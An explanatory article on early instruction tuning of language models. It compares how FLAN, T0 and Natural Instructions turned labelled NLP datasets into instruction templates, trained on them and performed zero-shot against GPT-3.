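# Instruction tuning on many research tasks: FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions as a route to zero-shot instruction following

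## What was instruction tuning meant to fix?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests in plain language. Researchers start from a model that has learned only to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on many tasks, each described by an instruction such as "Translate this sentence to French". If the method works, the model will also carry out instructions for tasks it was not trained on. Three groups published the early work in 2021: the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners with a dataset named Natural Instructions, Google with a model named FLAN, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, with a model named T0. All three built their training data by rewriting labelled datasets that other researchers had made to study translation, question answering, sentiment and other standard problems of natural language processing (NLP).

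### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. It is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. When a user types a passage, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The result is a likely continuation of the prompt. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with another question instead of an answer, because people post lists of questions.

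In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the kind of instructions that researchers give to paid crowdworkers. One task was to read a photo caption and write three sentences about the photo: one certainly true, one possibly true and one certainly false. For a caption about people gathered in the woods around some trees and a ladder, GPT-2 produced more scenery, with a tree on the left, a ladder on the right and a rainstorm rolling in. Only 0.4% of its outputs on this task were correct. Another task was to write questions about a news story. The instructions ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained a forbidden question. Even when the instruction was just to write the nth word of a sentence, accuracy was 2%. A model this small may simply be unable to count words, but it is harder to attribute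 the extra scenery to a lack of ability.

### GPT-3, with and without examples

OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Until then, the usual practice was to fine-tune a separate copy of a model for every task, which took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples each time. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model's weights unchanged and specified the task in the prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the input. One-shot use adds a single solved example, and few-shot use adds several, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit. Because the examples don't change the weights, each new prompt has to include them again.

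GPT-3's results differed a lot with and without examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN, lists GPT-3's French-to-English translation at 21.2 BLEU zero-shot and 39.2 BLEU with 64 examples. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the short word sequences in a machine's translation match those in a human one. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a single example. The last three rows below are tests of factual knowledge, which GPT-3 had to answer with no text to consult.

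| Task | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

One solved example nearly doubles the Romanian translation score, and the next 63 add less than a point. One pair of sentences can't teach a model Romanian, so the model must have had the ability already, and the instruction alone failed to elicit it. Part of the zero-shot failure, at least in translation, was therefore that the prompt did not make clear what was wanted.

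Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this idea. They reran the French task on Curie, a smaller model of the GPT-3 family, and got 18.7 BLEU with OpenAI's zero-shot wording and 27.9 with ten examples. They then tried a new prompt with no examples, which had only "French:" followed by the sentence to translate, and "English:" on the next line. It scored 33.3. Adding one solved example to this prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model continued the example as if it were part of a story.

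This result comes from one task, and Reynolds and McDonell had to guess the sizes of the models. On the next smaller model, the colon prompt did slightly worse than a prompt with ten examples (23.5 against 25.1). Still, a gain of almost 15 points without any examples is hard to reconcile with the view that examples teach the task. Reynolds and McDonell argue that examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned.

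Later work on GPT-3 points the same way. Zero-shot translations often come out in the wrong language, and *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) describes a signal in the prompt that makes this rarer and brings English-to-Russian quality close to the few-shot level, with no examples. LaMDA-PT, the base model behind FLAN, had an even wider gap than GPT-3: 7.2 BLEU zero-shot from French to English, 34.7 with five examples. (Its prompts were ones that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3, which may have held the zero-shot score down.)

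Examples don't reliably fix the problem, though. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage shows that exactly one word should follow. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples, but fell to 72.5% with only one. Few-shot prompting also requires the user to find or write solved examples for each new task. Instruction tuning was meant to produce a model that did as well with the instruction alone as with examples.

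### Natural language inference

Some zero-shot failures don't look like misunderstandings. The clearest example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the standard test task in this literature. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning that it could be true or false. For example, Efrat and Levy use the premise "A man wearing a hat is walking". The hypothesis "A man walking" follows from it, "A man sitting on a bench" contradicts it, and "A man wearing a blue hat is walking" is neutral, since the hat may be any colour.

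In the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) explain that they kept natural language inference (NLI) for testing because people find the task intuitive, even though hardly anyone has been taught to classify pairs of sentences. A model that generalises from instructions should manage it too.

Examples helped GPT-3 on only some tasks. On the second round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, it scored 35.4% zero-shot and 34.0% with 50 examples, where guessing gives 33.3%. Fifty examples should make the task clear, so either GPT-3 lacked the ability or a list of examples was a poor way to draw it out, and we can't tell which from these scores. On CB, another NLI dataset, 32 examples raised GPT-3's score from 46.4% to 82.1%, although CB's validation set has only 56 items. Communicating the task better could therefore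 be expected to close some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

### Earlier attempts at one model for many tasks

Researchers wanted a single model for many language tasks well before GPT-3. They used multitask learning, which trains one model on the combined data of several tasks in the hope that what it learns from one task helps with the others. The tasks need a common format because one may require a label, another a few words copied from a text, and another a whole translation.

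McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, used question answering as that format. They turned ten tasks into triples of question, context and answer, so that translation became the question "What is the translation from English to German?" with the English sentence as context. They hoped that questions in natural language would let a model generalise to completely new tasks, but their results were narrower. The model, whose training included one NLI dataset, scored 62% on another without further training and 87% after fine-tuning. It also still worked when they replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry". But they had to fine-tune it again for an unfamiliar kind of task, such as picking out the names in a text. They also didn't start from a large pretrained language model, so the model had no existing abilities for the questions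 to elicit.

*UnifiedQA* (2020) started from a pretrained model and used a single system for four formats of question answering that earlier work had treated separately. It performed on a par with eight systems that each specialised in one dataset. It also did well on many datasets it hadn't been trained on, provided they came in a format it had seen. But it only covered question answering, so someone who wanted a sentiment label or a summary would have had to rephrase the request to fit one of the four formats.

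The Turking Test, from October 2020, dealt with actual instructions. Efrat and Levy pointed out that an instruction can state outright what not to do, which examples can only hint at. They offered a test but trained no model, and they could not check whether a much larger base model would do better because OpenAI had not yet given them access to GPT-3.

Two papers of April 2021 came closer. *CrossFit*, by Ye, Lin and Ren, trained models on a collection of tasks and then measured their performance on tasks outside it, the basic design of the work that followed. It measured few-shot performance, so each new task still needed some solved examples, and Wei and colleagues remark that it put less emphasis on instructions. The "meta-tuning" of Zhong, Lee, Zhang and Klein aimed at better answers to plain-language prompts, but it recast all its datasets as yes/no questions, a format that doesn't suit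 tasks such as translation. Sanh and colleagues object that methods with one fixed format typically fail on new wordings and on tasks that the format cannot express.

### Two ways to teach a model to follow instructions

None of these projects had combined a large pretrained model, a broad mixture of tasks in varied plain-language wordings, and a zero-shot test on kinds of task left out of training. There were two obvious sources of training data.

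NLP researchers had already accumulated hundreds of labelled datasets, and adding a sentence or two of instruction to each record turns them into training material. Wei and colleagues reused existing datasets because creating that many tasks from scratch would have taken a lot of resources. Sanh and colleagues also had a theoretical motive. According to an influential hypothesis, base models can do new tasks because web text already contains examples of many tasks. A page of trivia questions with answers, for instance, is training data for question answering. If this incidental training produces some generalisation, training explicitly on many tasks might produce more of it, and in a smaller model.

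OpenAI took the expensive option with its InstructGPT models and collected new data from people. This is human-feedback training, usually abbreviated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and in outline it has three steps:

1. People write demonstrations, which are good responses to a range of prompts, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them from best to worst. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer.
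3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model, by trial and error, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

Instruction tuning on research datasets and training on human feedback were both meant to produce a model that does what the prompt asks, but they measure success differently. With research datasets, success mostly means matching a stored answer on tasks that academics found worth measuring. Few members of the public need some of these tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence entails another. Human-feedback training instead measures success by the preferences of the people who rank the model's answers. This covers open-ended requests, such as a letter or a piece of advice, but requires a great deal of paid human judgement.

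The main papers appeared within eighteen months:

- April 2021: Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, present Natural Instructions, with 61 tasks and the instructions that the makers of the original datasets had written for their crowdworkers.
- September 2021: Google presents FLAN, a model of 137 billion parameters with a training collection of 62 datasets.
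- October 2021: BigScience presents T0, with 11 billion parameters and instructions from volunteers in eight countries.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues.
- April 2022: Super-NaturalInstructions extends Natural Instructions to more than 1,600 tasks.
- October 2022: Google presents Flan-PaLM, which applies the FLAN method to a model of 540 billion parameters and some 1,800 tasks.

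## How is a labelled dataset turned into instructions a model can learn from?

A labelled dataset is a table of records. One record in an NLI dataset might hold the earlier example of the man in the hat: the premise "A man wearing a hat is walking", the hypothesis "A man wearing a blue hat is walking" and the label "neutral". The record doesn't include an instruction for what to do with the two sentences, so someone has to add one.

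Researchers had turned records into text before FLAN. Google's T5 models, one of which became the base of T0, received each record with the dataset's name in front, as in "cb hypothesis: … premise: …", where "cb" is the name. Wei and colleagues point out that such a tag would not work zero-shot. OpenAI's prompts for GPT-3 imitated text that might have appeared in its pretraining data, and ended with "true, false, or neither? answer:" so that the label was a likely continuation. FLAN's instructions resemble what one would ask a person. Base models handle such instructions badly. When Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

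### FLAN's templates

A template is a fixed wording with slots for the fields of a record. With the hat record in its slots, one of FLAN's NLI templates gives the model this input:

> A man wearing a hat is walking.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "A man wearing a blue hat is walking"?
>
> OPTIONS:
> - Yes
> - It's impossible to say
> - No

The model should learn to answer "It's impossible to say". The OPTIONS list appears only in classification tasks, where the answer has to be one of a few labels. For tasks such as translation, the model writes its own answer.

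Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of their 62 datasets, because even datasets of the same type differ in details. For example, one contains movie reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. During training, the software picks one of the ten templates at random for each record. The instructions are short, averaging 8.2 words according to *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022).

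The software inserts the fields unchanged, so the result isn't always good English. One dataset of yes/no questions produced "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?" Templates don't remove errors in the records either. The FLAN paper's sample translation record pairs an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a German sentence about a slope in Loyermoor. If the mistake is in the dataset and not only in the paper's copy, a model that trains on this record learns from a wrong translation as though it were right.

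Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. A record in a sentiment dataset contains a review and a label, and the usual template supplies the review and asks for the label. A reversed template puts the label into the instruction and makes the review the answer, so the model has to write, say, a negative movie review. For the hat record, a reversed template could supply the premise and ask for a sentence that may or may not be true, with the sentence about the blue hat as the stored answer. (GPT-2 failed at almost exactly this task in the Turking Test.)

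Wei and colleagues added reversed templates for variety. These templates probably also give the model practice with longer answers, since a classification answer is usually a word or two, while a reversed template can ask for a review that fills a paragraph.

### T0's templates and the public pool

Sanh, Webson and colleagues split each template into two parts. The input template produces the text that the model receives, and the target template produces the answer. One of their examples for NLI looks like this:

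- Input template: If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?
- Target template: {Choices[label]}
- Choices: yes, maybe, no

In this format the record's label is a number: 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. The software uses it to pick a word from the list of choices, counting from zero. The hat record has the label 1, so its answer is "maybe". Each template has its own list, and another template for the same dataset could use "true", "neither" and "false". The model therefore can't rely on memorising one set of labels for each dataset.

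The BigScience team built PromptSource, an application for browsing datasets and writing templates for them, and invited researchers to contribute through an open call. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions took part. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets when the T0 paper appeared. The team trained T0 on 39 of these datasets, with about eight templates each.

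The main guideline was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand the template. The team also removed templates that required explicit counting or numerical positions. For instance, some question-answering datasets mark the answer by its position in a passage, but the templates have the model copy out the words instead. Contributors could otherwise write as they liked. In one template for a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, for example, the user is a site administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

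This openness was deliberate, because Webson and colleagues wanted a model that could handle many wordings and there was no agreement on what made a prompt effective. P3 also includes reversed templates, such as writing a document from its summary or a question to fit an answer. The team trained T0 on them but didn't report results, because the published scores for these datasets cover only the original task.

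### Instructions written for crowdworkers

People wrote the templates for FLAN and T0 after the datasets existed, by looking at finished records and thinking of a way to ask for the answer. Mishra and colleagues instead used the instructions that crowdworkers had followed to produce the data. They requested these instructions and the workers' raw output from the makers of nine datasets, most of which were for question answering.

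Instructions of this kind usually describe a series of steps. Those for QASC, a dataset of science questions, had seven steps, and those for MC-TACO, which deals with common sense about time, had 19. Mishra and colleagues turned the steps into separate tasks. The QASC tasks include writing a fact, combining two facts, writing a question, answering it and inventing a wrong answer. Splitting instructions this way produced most of the 61 tasks in Natural Instructions from only a few datasets, and many of the tasks are not in any standard benchmark.

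They then sorted each set of instructions into the same fields. None of the 61 tasks is NLI, so the entries on the right are invented to show how the format would work for it.

| Field | Purpose | Illustration for NLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Names the task and the skill | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
| Prompt | A one-sentence command | Answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". |
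| Definition | The full instructions | Assume that the first sentence is true. Answer "entailment" if the second must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. |
| Things to avoid | Excludes unwanted answers | Do not guess at details that the first sentence leaves out. |
| Emphasis and caution | Repeats the warnings that the original instructions stressed | A statement that is merely likely is still neutral. |
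| Positive example | A solved input, with a reason | "A man wearing a hat is walking" and "A man walking": entailment. The second sentence only leaves out the hat. |
| Negative example | A wrong answer, with a reason and a suggested correction | "A woman is reading on a train" and "A woman is going to work": entailment. She could be going anywhere, so the answer should be "neutral". |

The new input, here the pair with the hat and the blue hat, comes after all this, and the model has to answer "neutral". The model does not receive the title.

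A task in Natural Instructions has an average of 4.9 positive and 2.2 negative examples, so the full instruction is a few-shot prompt by the usual definition, whereas FLAN and T0 trained mainly on instructions without solved examples. Its task definitions are also longer, averaging 134.4 words against 24.8 in P3, according to Wang and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues report only 65.5 tokens for the definition field. The higher figure apparently also counts the things to avoid and the cautions, since the three fields add up to almost exactly that length.

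Preparing a task took between 6 and 34 hours. Most of the variation came from extracting inputs and answers from the workers' raw files, which each dataset stored differently. Mishra and colleagues also corrected typos, cut repetition, and wrote negative examples and reasons where the originals had none, so the text differs slightly from what the crowdworkers saw. As a check, they gave 240 inputs from 12 of the tasks to independent annotators, who answered more than 96% correctly.

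Fuller instructions may be easier for a model to use. On one question-answering dataset, OpenAI's instruction-trained GPT-3 scored 47 with the fuller Natural Instructions wording and 43 with the P3 wording. On another, it scored 10 and 6 respectively. Two datasets aren't enough to confirm this, especially as the wordings differ in more than length.

### How Super-NaturalInstructions grew to 1,616 tasks

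Each task could take up to 34 hours, so a small team could not have added many more. Wang and colleagues invited contributions from volunteers and from students at Arizona State University, some of whom added tasks as a class project. Together, 88 people contributed 1,616 tasks, 576 of them not in English. The tasks came from public datasets, intermediate steps in crowdsourcing projects, and contributors' own ideas for simple synthetic problems, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. When a dataset already had instructions for crowdworkers, contributors were to use those if they could.

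Contributors submitted each task as a file on GitHub. A program first checked the file for missing fields, duplicate records and very uneven labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions, usually in four to six rounds over several days, before accepting the task. Finally, crowdworkers commented on the instructions for the English tasks, and one of the paper's authors revised them. Tasks in other languages didn't go through this step because good crowdworkers were hard to find.

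Super-NaturalInstructions has a simpler format than Natural Instructions. Each task has a definition and a set of positive and negative examples, and each example comes with a short explanation. There is only one definition per task, whereas FLAN has ten wordings for each dataset, so the variety comes from the number of tasks, which fall into 76 types. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset still leans towards English and short answers. They used it to train Tk-Instruct, a T5-based model that normally receives the definition and two positive examples.

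### The training objective

Once the records are text, the training itself is ordinary. The aim is to find the model weights that maximise

log p(y | I, x)

averaged over the training records. Here *I* is the instruction, *x* is the input (the premise and hypothesis, for example) and *y* is the stored answer. The expression p(y | I, x) is the probability that the model gives to this answer when it has received the instruction and the input.

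An answer usually has several tokens, and the model produces them one at a time. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log p(y | I, x) = log p(y₁ | I, x) + log p(y₂ | I, x, y₁) + …

If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45, and the logarithm of that is about −0.8. If the model were certain of the answer, the logarithm would be 0, the highest possible value. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the average logarithm over the training examples closer to 0.

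Instruction tuning works in much the same way as pretraining and mainly changes the text that the model learns from. In T0's case, only the tokens of the answer count towards the training loss, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the instruction or the input.

The training objective rewards only the stored answer. This does little harm in NLI, where the template fixes the permitted labels. But if the instruction is to write a negative movie review, thousands of answers would do, and the record contains only one. Over many records, the model learns to write the kind of review that the dataset happens to contain.

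### How often each dataset comes up

Datasets differ enormously in size. If the software drew records from one large pile, the biggest datasets would take up most of the training and the model would hardly ever see the small ones. Wei and colleagues therefore took at most 30,000 records from any dataset, and also limited how much its size could count when the software chose what to draw from. With *n* for the number of records in a dataset and *K* for the limit, its share of the training is

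share = min(n, K) / sum of min(n, K) over all datasets

where min(n, K) means the smaller of the two numbers. FLAN used K = 3,000. Take three datasets with 250, 30,000 and 30,000 records. The first counts as 250 and each of the others as 3,000, which adds up to 6,250.

| Records in the dataset | Share with K = 3,000 | Share without the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 48% | 49.8% |
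| 30,000 | 48% | 49.8% |

The small dataset comes up almost ten times as often with the limit as without it, while the large ones come up only slightly less often. These sizes are realistic, as the training set of CB, one of the NLI datasets, has 250 records. The drawback is that each record of the small dataset comes up ten times as often as a record of a large one, so the model has more opportunity to memorise it.

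T0's limit is far higher, at 500,000 records. Webson and colleagues left datasets up to that size whole, so the three datasets above would keep their uncapped shares if they had equally many templates. A larger dataset counts as 500,000 divided by the number of its templates. Taken literally, this rule means that with ten templates each, a dataset of 600,000 records counts as 50,000 while one of 400,000 counts in full, so the smaller dataset comes up eight times as often.

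Natural Instructions needed no such formula because Mishra and colleagues kept at most 6,500 records for each task.

### Two kinds of model

The projects also started from different kinds of base model. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT are decoder-only models, which process the instruction, the input and the answer as one sequence from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the hat example, the model processes the premise without any information from the hypothesis or the question.

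T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models, which consist of two connected networks. The encoder processes the whole input, and each token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it. The decoder then generates the answer from left to right and can use the encoder's output at every step. This design suits templated task data because each record consists of an input and an answer.

However, Google had pretrained T5 to fill in missing pieces of web text, and a model trained only this way is poor at continuing a text. BigScience therefore used a version that had been trained for another 100 billion tokens on ordinary text prediction.

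| | Natural Instructions | FLAN | T0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | BART-base | LaMDA-PT | T5, with extra text prediction |
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
| Parameters | 140 million | 137 billion | 11 billion |
| Training tasks | 49 of the 61 tasks in the main test | 62 datasets, less those kept for testing | 39 datasets |
| Length of training | 3 epochs | 30,000 steps | 27 hours on 512 TPUv3 cores |
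| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, a step is one update of the weights, and the learning rate controls the size of each update. T0's learning rate looks high compared with the others but was standard for T5. Webson and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on validation data from the training datasets. They did not use the test tasks to choose it, because that would have required solved examples of tasks that were meant to be new to the model.

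A comparison of FLAN with T0 can't show which templates were better, because the models differ in size by a factor of 12, as well as in architecture, pretraining and datasets.

### What the training cost

Instruction tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained one version of FLAN in about 60 hours on 128 cores of TPUv3, a Google chip for machine learning. The training ran for 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in LaMDA-PT's pretraining. At 8,192 tokens a step, that is about 246 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion that LaMDA-PT had trained on. Wei and colleagues trained a separate version for each group of tasks that they wanted to test, so they had to repeat this process.

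Training T0 took 27 hours on 512 cores, or nearly 14,000 core-hours, compared with fewer than 8,000 for a version of FLAN. T0 is the smaller model, but it needed more computing because it processed far more text, with about a million input tokens in every step. This was still under 3% of the core-hours that Google had used to pretrain T5.

The FLAN and T0 projects both saved time by packing several short records into one sequence. They also cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens and answers at 256. Documents in most summarisation datasets average more than 1,024 tokens, so Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on summarisation but did not test it on that task.

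### Choosing among permitted answers

FLAN and T0 used rank classification to turn the model's output into a label on classification tests. The software computes log p(y | I, x) for each permitted answer y and takes the answer with the highest value as the model's choice. For the hat record with the T0 template, it scores "yes", "maybe" and "no", and marks the model correct if "maybe" scores highest. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't be marked wrong for an unexpected phrase or a rambling answer.

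This method can misjudge a model because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "certainly" 0.15, "it does" 0.10 and "no" 0.25. The positive answers total 0.45, but the ranking compares only "yes" with "no", so it records "no". A long answer such as "It's impossible to say" can also be at a disadvantage against "No", because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Webson and colleagues made no correction for length.

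Wei and colleagues added the OPTIONS list because the same answer can be phrased in several ways. A model trained on thousands of records with such a list can learn that the answer is always one of the items, word for word, and so put its probability on "Yes" instead of spreading it over "certainly" and "it does". The T0 template for the hat record has no list, so a reader could reasonably answer "not necessarily".

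The two Natural Instructions projects have the model write its answer freely instead of ranking possible answers. The software then compares that answer with the stored one using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words the two share. Wang and colleagues consider this a more realistic test because it makes no assumptions about the particular task. But when the task is to correct a sentence's grammar, a model that copies the sentence unchanged can still score highly.

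## Could the trained models do tasks they had never seen?

All three projects reported that their models could do new tasks from instructions, often better than GPT-3, which was larger than any of them. The significance of this result depends on how much the new tasks differed from the training tasks. A model that does well on one natural language inference dataset after training on several others may have learned only that type of task.

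### What counted as unseen

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or NLI. They called a dataset unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster, so they needed a separate version of FLAN for each test. They also removed tasks closely related to the test task. Paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, resembles NLI, so the version tested on NLI trained on neither.

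This is a strict rule, but it means that the scores reported for FLAN come from several models.

Webson and colleagues trained one model and tested it on four types of task that they had kept out of its training:

- NLI
- coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a word such as "she" refers to
- sentence completion, which means choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- word sense disambiguation, which here means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

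They also kept the datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3 out of T0's training, to make the comparison fair.

Unlike FLAN's NLI version, T0 trained on paraphrase detection. Webson and colleagues argue that this task differs from NLI because two sentences are paraphrases only if each entails the other. "A man wearing a hat is walking" entails "A man walking", but the reverse doesn't hold. One of them checked two of the NLI datasets, ANLI and RTE, and found almost no entailments that were also paraphrases.

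Some overlap between training and test tasks is hard to avoid, because a question about a text can test almost any skill. T0's training data includes Quoref, a set of reading questions that require coreference resolution, although that is one of the four test tasks. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets may contain such questions, and say that inspecting every dataset for them was impractical.

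Mishra and colleagues divided their 61 tasks in four ways, which differ in how much related material stays in the training data.

| Split | Tasks for testing | Related tasks still in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12 tasks, two from each of six categories | Most tasks of the same categories |
| By category | All 13 question-writing tasks | Other tasks from the same datasets |
| By dataset | All tasks from QASC, the science questions | Question writing for other datasets |
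| Single task | Writing questions for QASC | All the other tasks, including those from QASC |

The random split is lenient, since a model tested on writing questions for one dataset has already been trained on eleven other question-writing tasks. The category split comes closest to FLAN's rule.

In all three projects, "unseen" refers only to instruction tuning. The base models may have met similar tasks in their pretraining text.

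### BART against GPT-3

Mishra and colleagues compared their fine-tuned BART with a GPT-3 more than a thousand times its size. The scores are in ROUGE-L.

| Test | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All QASC tasks | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| QASC question writing | 20 | 56 | 33 |

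BART without instructions is a weak baseline because it receives a passage without being told whether to write a question, an answer or a label. On the classification tasks in the random split, it scored 0 without instructions and 52 with them, which accounts for about half of the total gain. The gains were only 4 points for writing wrong answers and 2 points for making small edits to a text. Verification, a category with just two tasks, both in the test set, showed no gain. The instructions clearly helped BART, but a large part of the help may have come from specifying which kind of output to write.

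Mishra and colleagues also found plenty of room for improvement. Separate BART models, each trained on one task's own data, scored 66 on average, about twice what BART scored from instructions.

BART's lead over GPT-3 depends on how the models are tested. In the category split, GPT-3 scored 33 and BART 17, so BART needed training on similar tasks to get ahead. The lead also depends on the negative examples in the instructions. Removing them raised GPT-3's score from 24 to 44 but BART's only from 32 to 35, which put GPT-3 ahead. Mishra and colleagues think that BART had partly learned to handle negative examples during training, while GPT-3 had no such training.

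This GPT-3 was "davinci-instruct", a version that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Mishra and colleagues left its output limit at the default of 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, which would cut off a longer question. The limit may also have helped in places by cutting off irrelevant text that the model tended to add. A different limit could have changed the result.

BART's answers show its ability better than its scores do. When asked to write questions, it most often erred by writing vague or nonsensical ones. From the fact that graduations are used to measure the volume of substances, it wrote "How many substances are there in volume?" From a fact about what to do if someone is not breathing, it wrote "If someone is breathing, begin with ventilation", which isn't a question and reverses the advice.

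### FLAN's results

FLAN outperformed zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. According to Google Research's *Introducing FLAN*, it also outperformed zero-shot prompting, presumably of the same model before tuning, on 21 of the 25.

For the comparison with GPT-3, Wei and colleagues used the template that scored best on a development set, which is a set of labelled examples set aside for such choices. Someone with a new task usually has no such examples, so the average over all templates is a better guide to what a user could expect. The table below uses that average for FLAN. The last column shows models trained on the task itself. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

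| Dataset | Guessing | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | FLAN zero-shot | Trained on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 33.3 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 (NLI) | 33.3 | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| French to English | – | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 45.6 |
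| German to English | – | 20.8 | 27.2 | 38.9 | 41.2 |
| English to German | – | 7.7 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| English to Romanian | – | 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 39.9 |

FLAN leads GPT-3 on every row, but the comparison also reflects differences between the base models. On RTE, LaMDA-PT was almost 10 points ahead of GPT-3 before any instruction tuning, which is about two thirds of FLAN's lead. The FLAN paper's abstract lists BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, among the datasets where FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin, but LaMDA-PT had already scored 81.0% before tuning, and FLAN averaged 80.2%. On OpenbookQA, instruction tuning accounted for FLAN's lead, since LaMDA-PT started well behind GPT-3 and FLAN finished 20 points ahead.

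The wording of the instruction still affected accuracy a great deal. On WNLI, a small NLI dataset, FLAN averaged 61.0% over ten templates and scored 74.6% with the best one. On CB, the standard deviation across templates was almost 15 points.

GPT-3's published scores probably have the same problem. Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten wordings from their collection. One was identical to OpenAI's and scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than guessing. Comparing FLAN's best template with OpenAI's prompt is therefore reasonably fair, but both scores are higher than an ordinary wording would get.

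FLAN's NLI results were also uneven. On the third round of ANLI, it did better than BERT-large, an older and much smaller model that had trained on the task. On SNLI, an easier dataset, it averaged 43.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 91.3% for a trained model. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it scored 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A person who understood the instructions would do far better, so FLAN had only partly learned to do NLI.

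Translation into English worked much better than translation out of it. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, which was about 90% English, and to a tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) designed around English.

### T0's results

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, with a sixteenth of the parameters. Three of the 11 datasets are the rounds of ANLI. Each T0 score is the median over all the prompt wordings in the collection, so half the wordings did at least as well as the reported score.

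| Dataset | Guessing | T5 before tuning | T0 | GPT-3 zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| CB (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 34.5 |
| StoryCloze (sentence completion) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |

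If OpenAI's published prompt was its best one, then judging T0 by its median score is a demanding standard. But T0 also had an advantage, because the same pool of contributors wrote its training and test prompts, so it had been trained on instructions in much the same style.

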